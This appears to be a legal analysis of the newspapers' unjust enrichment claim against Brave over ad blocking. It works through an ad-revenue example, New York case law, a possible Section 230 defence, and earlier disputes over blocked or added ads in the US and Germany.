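Suppose a reader opens a Times article in Brave, and Shields blocks one ad. The reader then opens a new tab and sees an image ad that Brave has sold. Schmetz has used a figure of $5 per thousand views for publishers' ad income. At that rate, the blocked ad would have earned the Times half a cent. Suppose also that the advertiser pays Brave $10 per thousand views, or one cent for the new-tab ad, and that the reader hasn't joined Brave Rewards.

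The table shows how much each company would earn from the two ads if the reader had acted differently.

| What the reader does | The Times earns | Brave earns |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the article in Brave with Shields on | 0 | 1 cent |
| Turns Shields off for the Times's site | 0.5 cents | 1 cent |
| Uses Brave but never opens the article | 0 | 1 cent |
| Uses a browser that doesn't block ads | 0.5 cents | 0 |
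| Uses another browser with an ad blocker | 0 | 0 |

Brave earns its cent whenever the reader opens that tab in its browser. Neither the article nor blocking the Times's ad adds to that amount. If the reader had joined Brave Rewards, 0.7 cents would go to the reader and 0.3 cents to Brave.

The newspapers' best answer is that many people choose Brave because it blocks ads, so without ad blocking Brave would have far fewer people to show its own ads to. That is very likely true, but Brave attracts those people by blocking ads across the web. The newspapers would have to work out how much of Brave's ad revenue comes from blocking ads on their sites.

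### New York's test for unjust enrichment

Under New York law, a plaintiff must show that the defendant gained something, that it did so at the plaintiff's expense, and that it would be unfair to let the defendant keep it. The state's highest court, the Court of Appeals, applied this test in *Georgia Malone v. Rieder* (2012).

The newspapers should find it easy to show that Brave gains from blocking their ads, because Brave sells its own ads and Shields helps it attract users. The two sides could still argue about how much Brave gains, since it passes 70% of some of its ad revenue to users.

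The newspapers lose money when Brave blocks an ad that a reader would otherwise have seen. Brave's revenue comes from different advertisers, and the amounts differ too. In a million visits like the one in the example, the Times would lose $5,000 and Brave would earn $10,000.

The newspapers are asking for Brave's revenue. In response, Brave could cite *E.J. Brooks v. Cambridge Security Seals* (2018), in which a manufacturer sought the development costs that a rival had saved by using its trade secrets. The Court of Appeals refused because a plaintiff can't claim the defendant's savings in place of its own losses. Brave would argue that the newspapers likewise can't claim its ad revenue in place of their own losses.

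The newspapers' own losses may be hard to prove. Some readers would have used another ad blocker anyway, so their use of Brave cost the newspapers nothing extra. Ad blockers also often stop the scripts that count visitors. PPC Land cites research by Ad-Shield, a company that works on ad blocking, in which blocked analytics affected 62% of the page views studied.

The newspapers would do better to focus on notification ads, which can appear while someone is reading their articles. According to AdExchanger, loading a page does not trigger these ads. But Brave chooses them based on interests it infers from what the user reads. If someone reads several Times articles about Portugal and then gets a notification about flights to Lisbon, the newspaper's work has arguably helped Brave sell that ad. Brave infers these interests on the user's device, so it may have no record connecting the ad to the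 articles.

*Georgia Malone* also suggests that the newspapers' claim may require a closer relationship with Brave. In that case, a consultant had researched some properties for a buyer, and a broker later obtained the research and earned a commission on a sale. The consultant sued the broker, but the court held that they had too little connection, even if the broker knew where the research came from. The newspapers have had some contact with Brave, but mostly to object to what it was doing.

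In *Paramount Film Distributing v. State of New York* (1972), the Court of Appeals said that judges deciding whether a defendant may fairly keep money should consider, among other things, whether the defendant behaved wrongfully or fraudulently. The newspapers can argue that Brave makes money from an audience their journalists helped bring to the web, while depriving the newspapers of the income that pays those journalists. They can add that Brave has known since 2016 that publishers object.

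Brave can answer that its users choose what to load and that no law requires anyone to view ads. If a newspaper can detect the blocker, it can ask readers to turn it off or refuse to show them the article. Brave could also ask why the Times waited ten years to sue. New York courts often apply a three-year time limit to unjust enrichment claims for money, so the newspapers may be unable to recover revenue from before November 2023.

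The newspapers also can't use unjust enrichment just because no other claim fits. In *Corsello v. Verizon* (2012), the Court of Appeals said unjust enrichment was not a "catchall" for plaintiffs whose other claims fail. Brave has a good chance of getting this count dismissed, mainly because the newspapers will struggle to show that its ad revenue came at their expense.

### Federal protection for filtering software

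Brave may also have a defense under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Section 230 is best known for protecting websites from liability for what their users post, but it also protects companies that give people the technical means to block material they find objectionable.

In *Zango v. Kaspersky* (2009), the Ninth Circuit applied Section 230's protection to security software that blocked Zango, a program that gave people videos and games in exchange for viewing ads. Brave could argue that its users likewise consider tracking ads objectionable. Section 230 doesn't limit intellectual property claims, but the newspapers would have trouble relying on that exception after insisting that this count has nothing to do with copying.

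The newspapers would cite *Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes* (2019), in which the same court refused to protect a company accused of blocking a rival's software for anticompetitive reasons. Brave competes with newspapers for advertisers' money, so the newspapers could argue that it has a similar motive. Neither decision binds a New York judge, and no report shows Brave raising Section 230.

### Earlier disputes over blocked and added ads

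For more than twenty years, publishers have been fighting software that interferes with their ads. In 2002, the Times and other publishers sued Gator, whose software showed pop-up ads over their websites. A federal judge in Virginia temporarily stopped the practice, and the parties later settled.

Another pop-up company, WhenU, did better in court in New York. Its software detected when someone visited a particular website and could then show a competitor's ad in a separate window. In *1-800 Contacts v. WhenU.com* (2005), the Second Circuit held that this was not a "use" of the contact lens seller's trademarks. The trial judge had found the seller's copyright claims unlikely to succeed.

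The case helps Brave somewhat, because WhenU's ads were more closely connected to the plaintiff's website than Brave's new-tab ads are to a newspaper article. But the Second Circuit was deciding a trademark question, not whether WhenU should give up its revenue. And unlike Brave, WhenU didn't remove the ads on web pages, though it covered parts of the pages.

*Fox Broadcasting v. Dish Network* (2013) is closer to ad blocking. Dish gave its satellite television customers a recorder that could skip the commercials in recorded shows. The Ninth Circuit refused to order Dish to stop. It said skipping ads did not affect Fox's copyrights, because Fox owned the shows and not the commercials. A federal judge in Manhattan also refused to block the feature when ABC challenged it the same year.

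These rulings support Brave's view that people may avoid ads without infringing the copyright in what they are watching or reading. They don't resolve the state-law claim, which the newspapers have framed to avoid copyright. Dish also differed from Brave in that it charged customers for its service and didn't sell new commercials to people who skipped the old ones.

German courts have come closest to answering the fairness question. The publisher Axel Springer sued Eyeo, the company behind Adblock Plus. Eyeo let some "acceptable" ads through and charged the largest publishers for this, usually 30% of the revenue. In June 2016, a court in Cologne ruled that the ad blocking was legal but that Eyeo could not charge Springer, Fortune (2016) reported. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled for Eyeo on both points in 2018. It noted that users decided whether to block ads and that publishers could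 deny access to those who did.

A New York judge might find that reasoning persuasive when considering fairness, but the German court was applying a statute on unfair competition. Eyeo's business also differed from Brave's, since Brave says it doesn't charge advertisers to let their third-party ads through, and Eyeo didn't sell its own ads on new tabs.

Springer then made a copyright claim, arguing that the code of a web page is a protected computer program and that an ad blocker unlawfully changes it in the reader's browser. The Hamburg courts rejected this. MediaPost quotes the copyright expert Julia Reda as saying that protection for software "does not extend to the outputs of software". In July 2025, the Federal Court of Justice overturned part of the Hamburg decision and sent the case back for a closer look at what the ad blocker does to the code.

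That ruling did not make ad blocking illegal in Germany. It also has little bearing on the unjust enrichment count in New York, because Springer's theory depends on copying and altering code, and the newspapers say this count does not depend on copying.
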